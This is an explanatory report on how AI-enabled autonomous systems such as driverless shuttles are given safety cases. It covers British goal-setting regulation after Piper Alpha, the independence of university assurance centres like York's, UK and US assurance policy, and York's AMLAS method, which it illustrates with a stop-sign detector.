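# Independent safety assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems and the role of university centres in regulation

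## What a safety case is and who examines it

Safety assurance means justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, and also the work of producing that confidence. Nuclear power stations, railways and oil platforms have gone through it for decades. Driverless vehicles, care robots and autonomous ships are harder to assure because they act with little human supervision and because much of their behaviour comes from machine learning, in which a computer derives the behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In Britain and a number of other countries, the organisation responsible for a dangerous system sets out its argument for safety in a document, or more often a set of documents, called a safety case, which other people then examine. Universities have supplied many of the methods for writing and examining safety cases, and the University of York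 has been especially active.

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle around a hospital campus. Cameras and laser sensors scan the road. A pedestrian detector, trained on many thousands of labelled street pictures, marks the people in view, and other software decides whether to brake. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) describes autonomous systems in general as working in a loop like this, in which they sense, understand, decide, act and then sense the changed scene. The detector belongs to the "understand" step. It is a machine-learning component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from data.

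The company also has to state the conditions in which the shuttle will run: campus roads, daylight, no more than light rain, and a maximum speed of 25 km/h. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and safety depends heavily on them. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could be physically the same machine in a factory and in a retirement home, with different hazards in each.

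The company derives safety requirements from the hazards. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 7 metres a second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 15 metres to stop, so the company might require the detector to pick out anyone on a crossing from at least 20 metres away. (The shuttle and its figures are invented.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the general procedure, in which engineers work out how a component could contribute to a hazard and then set safety requirements for that component. Verification means checking by test, analysis or proof that the detector meets its requirement.

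Verification alone does not settle whether the shuttle is safe. Twenty metres may be the wrong figure, or the test pictures may be too easy. Somebody has to explain why these tests, together with what is known about the brakes, the route and the passengers, show that the shuttle is safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

That explanation is the safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the author must show to be true with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the facts that support it, such as test results, calculations and operating experience. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to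 leave out. For example, a folder of test reports provides evidence but no argument for why those tests are enough.

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram. Goal structuring notation, which originated at York in the early 1990s, is a common way to do it, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), issued by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the symbols. Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. "Context" fixes the conditions under which a claim holds, and a circle called a "solution" refers to an item of evidence. In words, a small part of the shuttle's case might run:

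- Goal 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers around the campus.
- Context: Campus roads, daylight, no more than light rain, at most 25 km/h.
- Strategy: Argue separately over each hazard on the company's hazard list.
- Goal 2, under one of those hazards: The detector picks out people on crossings from at least 20 metres. Evidence: results of tests on pictures kept out of training.

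A full diagram would have many more goals beside Goal 2, including some for the brakes. By drawing them under Goal 1, the author asserts that Goal 1 is true if all of them are true. The diagram does not prove that assertion, and SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument. But the diagram helps a critic see what to question. A critic might ask whether the hazard list is complete. An author who cannot prove that it is can record completeness as an assumption, which the standard defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. A critic might also ask whether the test pictures include people in wheelchairs, who are common on a hospital campus. If they don't, the critic has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The 2021 version of the standard added symbols for recording such challenges in the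 diagram.

Safety case writers usually start with an argument pattern, a reusable template with gaps for the particular system. York's methods for machine-learning components and for whole autonomous systems guide users through the work needed to fill in these templates. The same form of reasoning can be used for properties other than safety. Engineers call the general form an assurance case, and safety cases and security cases are two types of it. A safety case does not have to include diagrams. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any notation and to ask whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety.

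### What counts as acceptably safe

The example depends on what "acceptably safe" means. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. In the usual technical sense, risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Habli argues that whether a risk is acceptable is a social judgement that depends on who bears it and what they get in return. In public debate, "AI safety" has a broader meaning. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, includes cybercrime and hypothetical superintelligence. The tradition behind safety cases has dealt mainly with physical injury.

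British law requires a dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for a risk, to reduce that risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reproduces in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The dutyholder must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and is excused from acting only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

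This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second laser sensor costs £20,000 per shuttle and would prevent harm valued at £12,000 over the vehicle's life. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify fitting it, but under ALARP the company would probably have to, since £20,000 is hardly in gross disproportion to £12,000. The company may refuse a measure with cost C and benefit B only if C > d × B, where d is greater than 1. The size of d is a matter of judgement, and HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance. The dutyholder bears the burden of proof, as Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore safety division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*.

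Carmakers use a different criterion, "absence of unreasonable risk". It comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for vehicle electronics, which treats a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. That standard covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. A companion standard, ISO 21448, applies the same criterion to harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a working detector does not recognise a person in a rain cape. For a learned detector, this second kind of failure is at least as worrying as a malfunction.

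A system can pass one test and fail the other. A shuttle might carry so little remaining risk that most people would call it reasonable, but if a cheap extra sensor would reduce the risk further, its operator would pass the automotive test and fail ALARP. Neither test sets a numerical limit on risk, which leaves open who should set one. In Britain's nuclear sector, a government-commissioned taskforce has called on ministers to take responsibility for defining tolerable risk, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*.

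### Piper Alpha and goal-setting regulation

Safety cases developed in industries where a single accident can kill many people. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces them to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence. One of the standard licence conditions is an adequate safety case. Chemical works came next. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and a dioxin release followed at Seveso in Italy in 1976. From 1984, British manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major hazards.

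The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after an explosion and a series of fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations, which the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented to the Commons in November 1990. Wakeham said that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and had found faults that led to successful prosecutions of the operator, Occidental (Hansard, 1990). Cullen criticised the system for paying too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Under the new regime, the operator would write a comprehensive safety case, and no new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted it. The offshore regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and safety case regulations for the railways followed in 1994.

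Formal acceptance was contentious because it went further than the rules for chemical works on land. Barrell pointed out that those rules only required a company to give information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. Barrell thought it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it.

Cullen also wanted regulations that mainly set goals, with some detailed rules kept where necessary. Wilkinson illustrates the difference with two British laws. The Power Press Regulations 1965 were prescriptive. Once the tools on a press had been set, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal, that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory to decide which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

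Goal-setting suits new technology, since no legislator could yet write the equivalent of the power press rule for a learned pedestrian detector. But it also gives industry a lot of freedom. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the North Sea regime, argued that oil companies had exploited the language of "modern goal-setting" to resist specific targets. Wilkinson's partial answer is that once the regulator accepts an offshore safety case, the operator commits an offence by departing from it, so the company's own description of its precautions becomes binding. This works only if the regulator has the staff to check. Inspection mattered for prescriptive rules too. Wilkinson credits the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, but doubts they would have achieved as much without active inspectors.

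Anyone checking a safety case has to look beyond the document, because Wilkinson reports that some well-run installations have poor safety cases and some poor installations have flattering ones. Much of the benefit comes from preparing the case. While doing so, one operator discovered long stretches of pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. Operators lose this benefit if they write a case only to get past the regulator. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance meant to make safety cases practical documents that operators use again.

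### Why machine learning upsets older software assurance

An assessor can check much conventional safety software by reading it. Engineers write down what the program must do, programmers write the code, and the assessor traces each requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that exercise them. Checking is easier when the system's surroundings are simple. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, an autonomous system with a good safety record, where physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and signals control the trains.

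The shuttle's detector has no such chain of requirement and code. Nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like, so the training pictures serve as the definition. Habli uses the term "under-specificity" for the gap between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify. This gap leaves an assessor without a firm requirement to test against. If few of the pictures show people on crutches, then without any engineer having decided it, the detector may be poor at finding them.

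Reading a detector's software does not help an assessor much in predicting its behaviour. A modern detector consists largely of millions of numbers adjusted during training. An assessor could inspect every one and still not know how the detector will respond when somebody steps off the kerb behind an open umbrella. This opacity also makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause.

Retraining a detector on new pictures can change numbers throughout the model, so an improvement with umbrellas may come with a loss somewhere else, and last year's test results no longer describe this year's detector. Moving the same software to a new setting can cause similar problems. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often assume that the data in training, testing and use all come from the same statistical distribution. Let x be a picture and y its correct label. When a model trained by day is used at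 night, the distribution of pictures, p(x), changes, while the correct label for a given picture, p(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. An input unlike the training and test data is called an out-of-distribution input.

Keeping a system within its operational design domain reduces the danger but does not remove it. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but even a rare European sign, which is inside it, may appear in too few training pictures for the model to learn it.

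McDermid and colleagues insist that established principles of safety engineering still apply, such as looking for any single fault that could cause an accident, and that machine learning calls for additional methods. They also admit that their own approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. Until someone can settle that, much depends on the judgement of the people who examine the case.

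### Who examines the case

The developer writes the safety case, though in regulated industries the operator often does. The shuttle's maker and the company running it would need to settle which of them is responsible for what. ONR insists that the dutyholder owns the safety case and must understand its assumptions and limits, even if contractors did the technical work. Wilkinson's reason for this is that only the operator knows the installation well enough to manage it safely.

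An independent assessor, who neither built the system nor wrote the argument, examines the case. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for product assessment, distinguishes degrees of independence by who does the work. If a separate safety team inside the shuttle company reviews the case, that is first-party assessment. If the hospital sends its own engineers before signing a contract, that is second-party assessment, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. The word "independent" alone can therefore mean little. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify a model before deployment, and a separate team within the developer's company might qualify. Third-party assessment also has a weakness, because the developer often pays the assessor.

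The regulator is the public authority that can permit, restrict or withdraw the system's use. Its approval leaves primary responsibility for safety with the operator, where Wakeham told the Commons it would always remain. The regulator also needs expertise to use its legal powers effectively. Cullen found the government's offshore inspectors "inadequately trained, guided and led", a finding that the opposition spokesman Frank Dobson read out in the same debate.

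An academic assurance body is a university centre that develops, teaches or carries out safety assurance but has no power to approve a product. The best-known British example is York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. Such a centre could affect the shuttle without examining it, because the company may fill in a York template and the assessor who checks the result may have learned the job from the same template.

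## The university centres: what they do, who pays them and how independent they are

The University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation began the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership on autonomous systems, in January 2018. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, the partnership followed recommendations in the foundation's own review of robotics. For six years the programme supported research at York and made smaller awards to collaborators elsewhere. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy succeeded it in January 2024 and continues to publish free guidance on assuring systems that learn.

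### The centre at York

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy divides its work into research, influence on regulation and policy, training, and public engagement. It calls itself the only research centre in the world dedicated to the safety assurance of AI, autonomous systems and robotics. That is true only if "dedicated" means working on nothing else, because several other institutions do similar work. Its priority sectors are shipping, health and social care, and cars, though it tries to write guidance that engineers in any industry can use.

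In late 2024 the University of York listed about 25 leaders, academics and researchers at the centre, plus administrators and doctoral students. Most are computer scientists or engineers, but there are also a philosopher who works on responsibility for harm and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Several came from industry. Simon Burton, who holds the chair in systems safety, spent decades managing research and engineering at companies including DaimlerChrysler and Bosch. Richard Hawkins, who researches safety cases, previously worked as a software safety engineer at the defence manufacturer BAE Systems and as a safety adviser in the nuclear industry.

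Training may be the centre's most direct route into regulation. Mark Nicholson, a York academic, is the lead presenter of short courses on autonomous systems and machine-learning safety. Customers include the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types in Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the National Health Service (NHS) and BAE Systems. Nicholson has therefore taught both regulators and a company that has to satisfy regulators.

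### Who pays for it

York and its funder, Lloyd's Register Foundation, give different sums for what looks like the same partnership. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes itself as a £10 million partnership. The Foundation also uses that figure, but on the same page it lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. York's staff list gives £12 million for the earlier programme.

The dates explain part of this, because the term of the £13.9 million grant covers both the 2018 programme and the present centre. The £10 million is the value of a partnership, which could include money, salaries or buildings that York contributes. The partnership figures of £12 million and £10 million cannot both be cash from the charity for separate periods, because they total £8.1 million more than the grant. Either York or another funder supplies a good part of the value, or the figures overlap. The first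 explanation seems more likely, but neither partner has explained the difference on these pages.

The grant averages roughly £1.2 million a year over its term, which would probably not pay for a team of 25, so the centre needs other income. York also hosts a £16.2 million doctoral training centre in the same field, under the government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation. BAE Systems pays for the part-time doctorate of one of its engineers, who is studying how to turn a safety case written during design into one that operators use.

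The main funder, Lloyd's Register Foundation, is a charity that owns Lloyd's Register, a classification society, which is a company that charges to check ships against technical rules. Shipping is one of the York centre's priority sectors, and a classification society would gain if York's methods became the accepted way to assure an autonomous ship. This is a commercial interest, though a mild one, because the society would gain more from good methods than from bad ones.

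### Centres that do other jobs

WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, concentrates on testing. It created the Safety Pool database with the company Deepen AI. The database is a library of driving situations that developers can run in simulation. An engineer working on the campus shuttle might search it for cases in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. WMG is closer to manufacturers than York is. It shares a research building at Warwick, the National Automotive Innovation Centre, with Jaguar Land Rover and Tata Motors.

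The Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, dates from 1983 and works mainly on statistics. Its researchers are known for calculating how much confidence a period of failure-free operation can justify, a question carmakers now face whenever they cite miles driven as evidence of safety. Robin Bloomfield, a professor at the centre, co-founded Adelard, a consultancy that developed a widely used notation for claims, arguments and evidence.

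Professors usually lead Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, but the institutes are not university departments. Government pays for roughly a third of their research budget, and they earn the rest through contracts with companies and competitive public projects. A manufacturer can hire an institute to work on the safety of its own product, which makes Fraunhofer closer to an engineering contractor than the British centres are. Burton was scientific director for safety assurance at Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems before joining York's centre.

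Singapore gave a university a more direct role in approval. In 2016 its Land Transport Authority, the state industrial developer JTC and Nanyang Technological University set up CETRAN, the Centre of Excellence for Testing and Research of Autonomous Vehicles. A test circuit with junctions, a bus stop and a rain simulator opened the following year. Developers had to demonstrate basic driving competence in tests run by CETRAN before the authority would allow their vehicles onto public roads for trials. The University of Michigan also tests vehicles on a closed site, Mcity, but has no such formal role in licensing.

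| Body | Main function | Part in approving a product |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York | Writes methods, trains assessors, advises regulators | None of its own |
| WMG, Warwick | Develops test scenarios and simulation | None of its own |
| Centre for Software Reliability, City St George's | Develops statistical methods for judging evidence | None of its own |
| Fraunhofer institutes | Do contract research and engineering for companies | None of their own |
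| CETRAN, Nanyang | Tests vehicles | Supplied results to the transport authority |

A mistaken method could affect every safety case that follows it, whereas a biased test result could put one unsafe vehicle on the road. However, outsiders are more likely to find a mistake in a method, because they can read the method.

### What independence means in the standards

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Reviewers are technically independent if they did not help build the system and form their own view of the problem. They are managerially independent if they report to different managers from the developers and choose what to examine. They are financially independent if someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developer cannot cut the review short if the findings are unwelcome.

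IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, requires safety assessors to be more independent when the consequences of failure are more serious. A person who did not do the work may be enough to assess a minor function, but an independent organisation must assess a function whose failure could kill many people.

A further standard, ISO/IEC 17020, applies to bodies that carry out inspections. Its 2012 edition defines them by type:

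- A Type A body is independent of all the parties. Neither it nor its staff may design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items that it inspects, and it may not belong to a legal entity that does.
- A Type B body is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation.
- A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation but may inspect for outside customers. It must keep inspection apart from its other work, and the same person may not normally design and inspect the same item.

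These standards have different rules on financial independence. A Type A inspector may be paid by the company whose product it inspects, and most are. Under IEEE 1012, however, the inspector is not financially independent if that company also controls the budget for the review.

Accreditation adds a check on the inspectors themselves, which the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) carries out in Britain. According to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the then Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), accreditation confirms that an organisation can certify, test or inspect "competently, impartially, and consistently". It covers a defined list of activities, so accreditation to inspect lifts is not evidence that a body can inspect a pedestrian detector. It also does not apply to research, teaching or policy advice, which make up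 most of the university centres' work.

Formal independence does not guarantee a good review. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, and a public inquiry found that it had failed in that role.

### Applying the tests to York and Singapore

The York centre states that "our work is independent," and no developer owns it. But its independence as an assessor would depend on the product and on any work York had already done for the product's developer.

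In the campus shuttle example, a York researcher could still inspect the shuttle under the Type A rules if the company had only filled in a template from York's website. But if York had advised the company on how far away the detector must pick out a pedestrian, the university would have taken part in the design and could not inspect the shuttle as a Type A body. At best it could act as a Type C body, using people who were not involved in the advice.

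The centre has a partnership with Keysight Technologies, an American maker of electronic test equipment. According to Design & Reuse's *Keysight Collaborates with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, a press release of September 2026, the partners will develop ways to produce evidence for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and explore methods of scoring safety. Keysight expects the research to inform its commercial product, AI Software Integrity Builder. The press release does not mention any sum of money.

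This is ordinary collaborative research, and it may well produce better tools. But York would be the wrong place for a carmaker to ask whether Keysight's safety score was valid. Burton's position adds to the difficulty. He convenes the international working group on AI safety in road vehicles and led the development of the specification ISO/PAS 8800. His job at York includes transferring research to industry, and the press release quotes him in support of the Keysight project, which involves work on a product for meeting that specification. He may know better than anyone what the specification requires, but because he helped to write it, he is badly placed to notice what it left out.

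John McDermid, the centre's director, has advised FiveAI, a British self-driving company, and SAIF Systems, which works on flight control. According to York's staff list, he is also a non-executive director of HSE and advised the regulator on its AI strategy. He has also advised the transport department and the Law Commission, which reviews the law for government, on self-driving vehicles.

The FiveAI work has little direct connection with his seat on HSE's board, because HSE does not approve cars for the road. The conflict would be sharper if he had advised a manufacturer whose robots HSE inspected. The advice to government on self-driving vehicles is closer to the FiveAI work, because the resulting rules apply to companies like FiveAI. York has published these roles, so others can ask whether they conflict, but its list does not give the dates, fees or terms that an outsider would need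 to judge how much each role matters.

Singapore is a harder case because the university there did testing. In 2019 Nanyang and Volvo unveiled a driverless electric bus. Nanyang had helped develop the bus and also housed CETRAN, the centre where it went through early tests. Under the Type A rules CETRAN could not have inspected the bus, because CETRAN belonged to the same legal entity as some of the developers. The main protection was that the transport authority kept the final decision.

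Yet the standards test only whether reviewers depend on the developer, not whether the developer, the reviewers and the regulator all depend on the same ideas, which may matter more at York. Suppose the shuttle company uses a York template, and the assessor and the regulator's official have both taken the same York course. No money has passed between them and nobody has reviewed their own work, so they pass all the formal tests. But if the template omits a way in which detectors fail, all three are likely to miss it.

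### The defence of mixed roles

Defenders of these arrangements can point out that few people understand both machine learning and safety engineering, and that most of them learned by working with developers. If HSE refused advice from anyone who had ever helped a company, it would lose many of the people who know how these systems fail. Lord Cullen criticised poorly trained offshore inspectors after the Piper Alpha disaster, which shows that an independent regulator can still lack competence.

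The government has encountered the shortage itself. When it set up a Centre for AI Measurement, it gave the contract directly to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement science. In its notice on Find a Tender, the official procurement site, it cited an "absence of competition for technical reasons" and a lack of reasonable alternatives. Buyers have to give a reason of this kind to avoid a competition, so the notice is only modest evidence of a shortage, and it concerns measurement more than safety cases, but it is consistent with the wider complaints about skills.

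The other part of the defence is that York gives its guidance away and submits its research to academic journals, so critics at other universities or rival companies can look for flaws in it. Few commercial consultancies expose their methods in this way. Publication is a good answer to worries about York's methods, provided that somebody outside its circle reads and tests them. It does little to answer worries about private advice, which only the client sees, or about particular safety cases, which companies usually keep confidential.

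The scarcity of experts is a reason to let the same people write methods, teach and advise, but a weak reason to let them assess a product they have advised on. A centre loses little by turning down such an assessment.

### Britain's plan for third-party assurance

The British government has tried to increase the supply of outside assessors. Its September 2025 roadmap covers all kinds of AI, including recruitment software and chatbots, and defines assurance broadly as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and estimated that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. Firms that assess other companies' systems were a relatively small part of the market.

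DSIT found that customers had little way to tell good assessors from bad ones. Certificates in AI assurance existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assurance firms told the department that they struggled to find staff who combined technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and they relied on in-house training for auditors.

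Access to information was a further barrier. Depending on the job, an assessor may need training data, the model's parameters, records of changes, or only management documents. Developers often withhold these to protect commercial secrets, and sometimes have not kept them in usable form. An assessor who cannot see the shuttle's training pictures, for example, has no simple way to find out whether they include people in wheelchairs. DSIT's last concern was innovation, because assessors had few places to develop new methods with the companies that build AI.

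DSIT considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. It put off certifying processes because that takes time and money, which small firms may lack, and could suggest that experts agree on best practice when they do not. It put off accrediting firms because there were too few standards to accredit them against. UKAS was only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems. The department left certification of AI products out of the plan.

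The measures that followed were a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework, work on what information assessors need, and an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Most of the money appears to have gone to the Centre for AI Measurement, which is part of the fund. NPL's contract for the centre is worth £10.5 million before tax (Find a Tender, 2026). The contract includes support for companies that develop assurance products, so some of the benefit should reach them.

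The consortium began an initial year of work in June 2026. It is led by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding organisations as UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), NPL, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith joined as "independent experts". No university assurance centre is among the founders, although Hall is a professor at Southampton.

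BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out the first year's work, which includes a skills framework, a statement of the information assessors need, and a voluntary code of ethics covering behaviour, independence and accountability. The code may lead to a professional register. It will need to define independence precisely, as the consortium's own membership shows. BSI sells an algorithm auditing service and is helping to define the skills auditors need. Smith runs a company that helps AI providers comply with European law. Hall is also a strategic adviser to NPL, another consortium member. All of this is public and none of it is improper, but "independent" here seems to mean only that the two experts do not sit for a member organisation.

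Qualifying individual assessors also does not change who pays them. A registered, well-educated assessor may still depend on the developer for the next contract.

A new prime minister then took office in the summer, and the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) announced on 22 July that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Penketh reported for BCS, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, that Kanishka Narayan, who had launched the consortium as a junior minister, became minister of state for AI and now attends cabinet.

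The new government has kept the work going. In September NPL was still asking for evidence to help decide which testing problems its centre should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists a video address by Narayan and a speech by an official from the new department in the programme for the centre's formal opening on 10 November. At the end of November, Buckley (2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. Buckley works for techUK, the technology trade association, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group and so has a stake in the plan's success.

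Substantive progress has been slower. techUK's *One year on* (2026), published for a stocktaking meeting in September, noted that the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Ministers may also be focused elsewhere. In October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, stressed legislation where necessary and the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose connecting the two efforts by having the institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure and having UKAS certify the firms that meet them. This would revive the firm-level approach that DSIT had considered premature a year earlier.

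### The American dispute over assurance laboratories

American hospitals faced the independence problem when some of them offered to test AI. In December 2023 Nigam Shah of Stanford University and colleagues proposed a nationwide network of laboratories for assessing AI in healthcare in the medical journal *JAMA*. His co-authors included leaders of the Coalition for Health AI. The coalition's founders included Stanford, Duke and the Mayo Clinic, and its members included Google and Microsoft. Two federal officials also signed the proposal: Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology.

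A laboratory might test a developer's model, such as one that predicts sepsis, on patient records the developer had never seen. It would report how well the model worked for different groups of patients, and a hospital could read the report before buying the model. The plan met a need, because many small hospitals cannot evaluate such a model themselves, while large academic hospitals have the records and specialists to do so.

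Those academic hospitals also develop AI, and some have commercial partnerships with technology companies, so a start-up might have to submit its model to a competitor for assessment. Republican members of the House of Representatives objected on these grounds and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. They were especially worried that a private coalition with large technology companies among its members might end up deciding which products could reach the market. The presence of federal officials on the coalition's board made that fear more plausible, and in 2024 Tazbaz and Tripathi gave up their non-voting seats.

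The coalition replied that the laboratories would be voluntary and that it did not want to be a regulator. It drafted certification rules based on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure would have helped a hospital interpret a report, but the start-up would still have had to show its product to a rival. A stronger rule would have barred a laboratory from testing any product that competed with its parent hospital's own, but so few hospitals were qualified that some products might have had no one to test them.

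Whatever the rules on conflicts of interest, a laboratory certificate could not have replaced local checks, because a model that does well on records from one academic hospital may do worse in a rural clinic with older patients and different equipment. The same problem of shifting data affects pedestrian detectors.

The federal government did not make the network part of its approval system. After the change of administration in 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, publicly distanced the department from the coalition. The coalition turned to guidance for hospitals, which it published that September with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals.

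## Arguing that a machine-learning component is safe

York's method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which safety engineers and developers go through while they build the component. At the end of each stage the team fills in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns form the component's safety case. The team may have to repeat stages, for example to collect more pictures or rewrite a requirement after a failed test.

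| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of validating them | The measurable requirements capture the intent of the original ones, and the model meets them |
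| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and a report justifying them; three data sets; a log and validation results | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The chosen model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it passes the internal tests |
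| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a log justifying the tests | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the hardware | A log of assumptions; a hardware validation report; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements once it is installed |

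*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a detector that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images, concentrating on stop signs.

### From a missed stop sign to a number

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed and hit somebody. In stage 1 the team turns this hazard into a requirement for the detector. It can divide the number of signs that a careful and competent human driver would miss in 1,000 miles by the number the car will meet in that distance, which gives a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign as the car approaches, so the team also works out in how many of them the detector must detect the sign correctly for the car to respond in time. As with the campus shuttle, speed and braking determine the distance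 at which detection must begin.

Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements, though they do not show the arithmetic behind the figures:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame, because another vehicle may hit a car that stops for nothing.
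- The detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car does not obey a sign meant for another road.

These figures can be judged only together with the rest of the car. If the camera supplies ten frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections would allow about six false stop signs a minute, so the decision software must wait for several detections before it brakes.

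If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could score 95% while missing one sign in twenty in every frame. At 50 km/h the car takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres and collects almost 60 frames of the sign. If the misses were random, the car would almost certainly detect it, but low sun or an overhanging branch can spoil every frame of one approach. To rule out a detector that misses some signs completely, the team would have to apply the limit to each sign separately.

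The argument for stage 1 explicitly assumes that the engineers who analysed the whole vehicle identified the right requirements. If they overlooked stop signs held by road workers, the detector could pass every later stage without anyone testing it on those signs.

In stage 2 the team translates the requirements into quantities that developers can measure. The detector draws a box around each sign it finds, and testers compare this with a box drawn by a person. Their measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

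IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

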